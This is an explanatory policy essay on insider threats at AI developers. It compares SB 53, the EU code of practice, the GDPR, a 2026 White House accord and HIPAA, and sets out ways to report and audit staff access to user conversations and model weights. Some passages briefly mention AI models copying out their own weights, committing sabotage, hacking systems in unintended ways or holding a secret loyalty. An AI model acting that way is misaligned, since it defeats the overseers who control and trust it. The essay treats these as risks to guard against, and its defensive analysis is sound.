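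The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its whistleblower provisions do not protect a support agent who reports a manager for reading an ex-partner's conversations, though California's general whistleblower law may. They also do not cover contract workers, who read many of the users' conversations.

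#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about insiders. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights. The measures also include making staff aware of insider threats, checking training data for signs of tampering and isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out. As Delaney and colleagues note, the code counts a model that steals its own weights or commits sabotage as an insider threat.

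Developers that sign the code also agree to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one is hurt. This makes the code much more useful than SB 53 for this purpose, but it focuses on weights and does little for a user whose conversations an employee has read.

#### Data protection

Users in the EU have to rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Employees may use personal data only on their employer's instructions, and the employer must take steps to ensure this. Snooping counts as a data breach, which the company must report to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the user.

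In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a snooping complaint from a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank and wanted to know who had looked at his account. The court held that he was entitled to know when people had consulted his data and why. He was not normally entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. A chatbot user in the EU can therefore formally request from a developer much of what Norwegian patients see on their health portal, though usually without the names.

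#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order and, with the leaders of six technology companies, an industry accord. Neither deals with insiders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the order directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed in the accord to four layers of checks. The first is internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly on hacking and biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team makes sure these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President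 Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but not employees who do so.

The last two layers could still help against executives, because an auditor who reports directly to independent directors doesn't need the chief executive's permission to raise a problem. A company could extend the auditor's work to insiders without changing the accord. But the directors may not be fully independent. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of its shareholder votes and can replace its board.

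The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that two weeks later, after the arrest at OpenAI, researchers were calling for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access.

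#### What hospitals have to do

US health privacy law (HIPAA) is decades older than any of these and has much stricter rules on snooping. Hospitals must record activity in systems that hold patient data, review those records regularly and punish staff who break the rules. They must also generally limit each use of a record to the minimum necessary, and tell patients about a breach within 60 days. HIPAA usually doesn't protect the same health information when someone shares it with an ordinary consumer chatbot.

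| Rule | What it protects | What it requires on insiders | Regular review of access logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public, and unreleased weights | A published plan of the developer's own design | Not required |
| EU code of practice | The public, and unreleased weights | Background checks, staff awareness, access limits | Monitoring of access to weights |
| GDPR | Personal data, including conversations | Staff use data only as instructed | Not spelled out, but regulators may expect it |
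| White House accord | The public | Nothing specific | Not mentioned |
| HIPAA | Patient records | Minimum necessary access and sanctions | Required |

The government enforces the duty to review logs. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million after someone used a former employee's login every day for a year to open the records of about 80,000 people. The group had access rules but had not regularly reviewed access to records, although its own risk assessments had identified the danger. UCLA's hospitals paid $865,500 in 2011 after two celebrity patients complained that staff had looked at their records.

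These cases also show that hospitals can ignore HIPAA for years. Nobody has measured how much snooping the law prevents, because no comparable group of American hospitals is exempt from it. But HIPAA gives investigators specific requirements to check. Under SB 53, a regulator who finds that nobody at a developer reads the access log has to look up whether the developer promised to read it. A short rule requiring AI developers to log each time someone opens a user's conversation, review the log and punish snooping would fill the largest gap in the table. OpenAI already tells users that it keeps such a log, so the extra work would mostly be reviewing it.

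### Reporting insider risks to regulators

SB 53 and RAISE let developers decide what to include in their reports on internal use. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format in which developers would argue, with evidence, that using a new model internally adds little danger beyond that of publicly available models. The argument about insiders has three parts, borrowed from criminal investigation.

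| Part | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much would the model help an insider do harm? | Trials comparing it with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | How likely is it that an insider wants to? | Vetting for high-risk jobs; broken security rules; how many people the company has flagged |
| Opportunity | Could they do it unnoticed? | How many people have each kind of access; how the company logs use; tests by people playing insiders |

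A regulator would learn more from the numbers than from the descriptions. A developer would report roughly how many employees and contractors can send requests to the model, train it further or access its weights, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. If the number who can use those versions rose from 30 to 600 in three months, the regulator would know to ask about the increase. The developer would also report every breach of security rules, even where it found no bad intent.

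Of the three kinds of evidence, Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to fail first, as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are only as reliable as the latest test of the controls, so the proposal calls for tests in which the pretend insider has a foreign intelligence service's resources. The proposal has no separate heading for executives, which is a gap. The company should at least list which senior people can approve their own access or change the logs.

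A developer would update the report every three months, or within 14 days if something undermined its argument, such as a much more capable model or an unexpected security incident. The report would have to include the best counterarguments to its conclusion and explain any evidence it left out.

#### Why much of it would be confidential

The evidence on insiders would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues reason that describing what triggers an alarm or how the company vets people would help a malicious employee evade both. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of security tests.

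Such details should be confidential, but confidentiality also hides weak controls from users, journalists and most of the company's own staff, and leaves a regulator as the only outside reader. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are worth little if regulators can't assess them. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is known mainly for its work on earthquakes and wildfires.

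A developer could safely publish more than the proposal expects. It could report how many times staff opened users' conversations last year, how many of those accesses had no recorded reason, and how many people it disciplined, because these figures would not help a thief. It could also state whether its controls apply to the chief executive, who would already know about any exemption.

### What an outside auditor could test

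An auditor can check some of these claims independently. The auditor first gets the list of accounts from the system that grants access, rather than from a manager, and compares it with the payroll. This exposes accounts with no owner, former employees who can still log in, and executives with permissions their jobs don't need.

Next, the auditor takes a random sample of log entries and traces each to a case. If a share p of all accesses is improper, the chance that a sample of n entries includes at least one of them is

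1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Entries checked | 1 in 100 improper | 1 in 1,000 improper | 1 in 12,000 improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 22% |

The last column corresponds to a manager who reads one of an ex-partner's conversations each week at the developer in the earlier example, where staff open 12,000 conversations a week. An auditor who checked 3,000 entries at ten minutes each would spend about 500 hours and would probably still miss that manager. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises any improper access they see. An auditor can therefore use a random sample to learn whether snooping is common, but it is a poor way to find one powerful person's misuse.

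The auditor should review every access by executives, administrators and the security team. These people rarely need to read conversations, so there may be only a few hundred log entries a year. The auditor should also ask who requested each access, because an executive's request will often be logged under an assistant's name. Any access connected with a leak investigation should be reviewed separately, because ByteDance employees obtained journalists' TikTok data while trying to find the source of leaks.

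Logs can't show activity that was never recorded, so some checks have to be live tests. The auditor could create an artificial user account, have a cooperating employee open its conversations without a case number, and see whether anyone notices. A senior manager who is in on the test could ask an administrator for access without the required approval. If the administrator agrees, the written rule isn't enough to prevent unapproved access. For model weights, the auditor can try to move a worthless file of the same size as the weights and time how long the alarm takes. The auditor can also ask for a test log entry to be altered, then check whether the change shows up against the copy held outside the administrators' control.

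An auditor can confirm that a model's instructions and weights in use are the ones that two people approved, and that no one person can replace them. But auditors cannot yet certify that a large model has no secret loyalty, so a company that advertised such a certificate would be misleading its customers.

Outside reviewers can also interview a few administrators and investigators privately, with little extra effort. They know who asks for exceptions, and may tell an outsider what they wouldn't put in a report to their boss.

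#### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient with executives who hire them and can decline to rehire them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues reported on a two-year randomised trial of several hundred factories there. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.

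Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Factory emissions are easier to measure than insiders' snooping on user data. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But it is rare experimental evidence that outside checks can change an organisation's behaviour, and that they work much better when the organisation doesn't choose the checker.

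AI developers could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund, with a regulator or an independent body assigning the auditors. They could adopt a weaker version now under the White House accord, with the board's independent committee appointing the auditor, setting the fee and receiving the findings before any executive does. US law has required roughly this for listed companies' financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.
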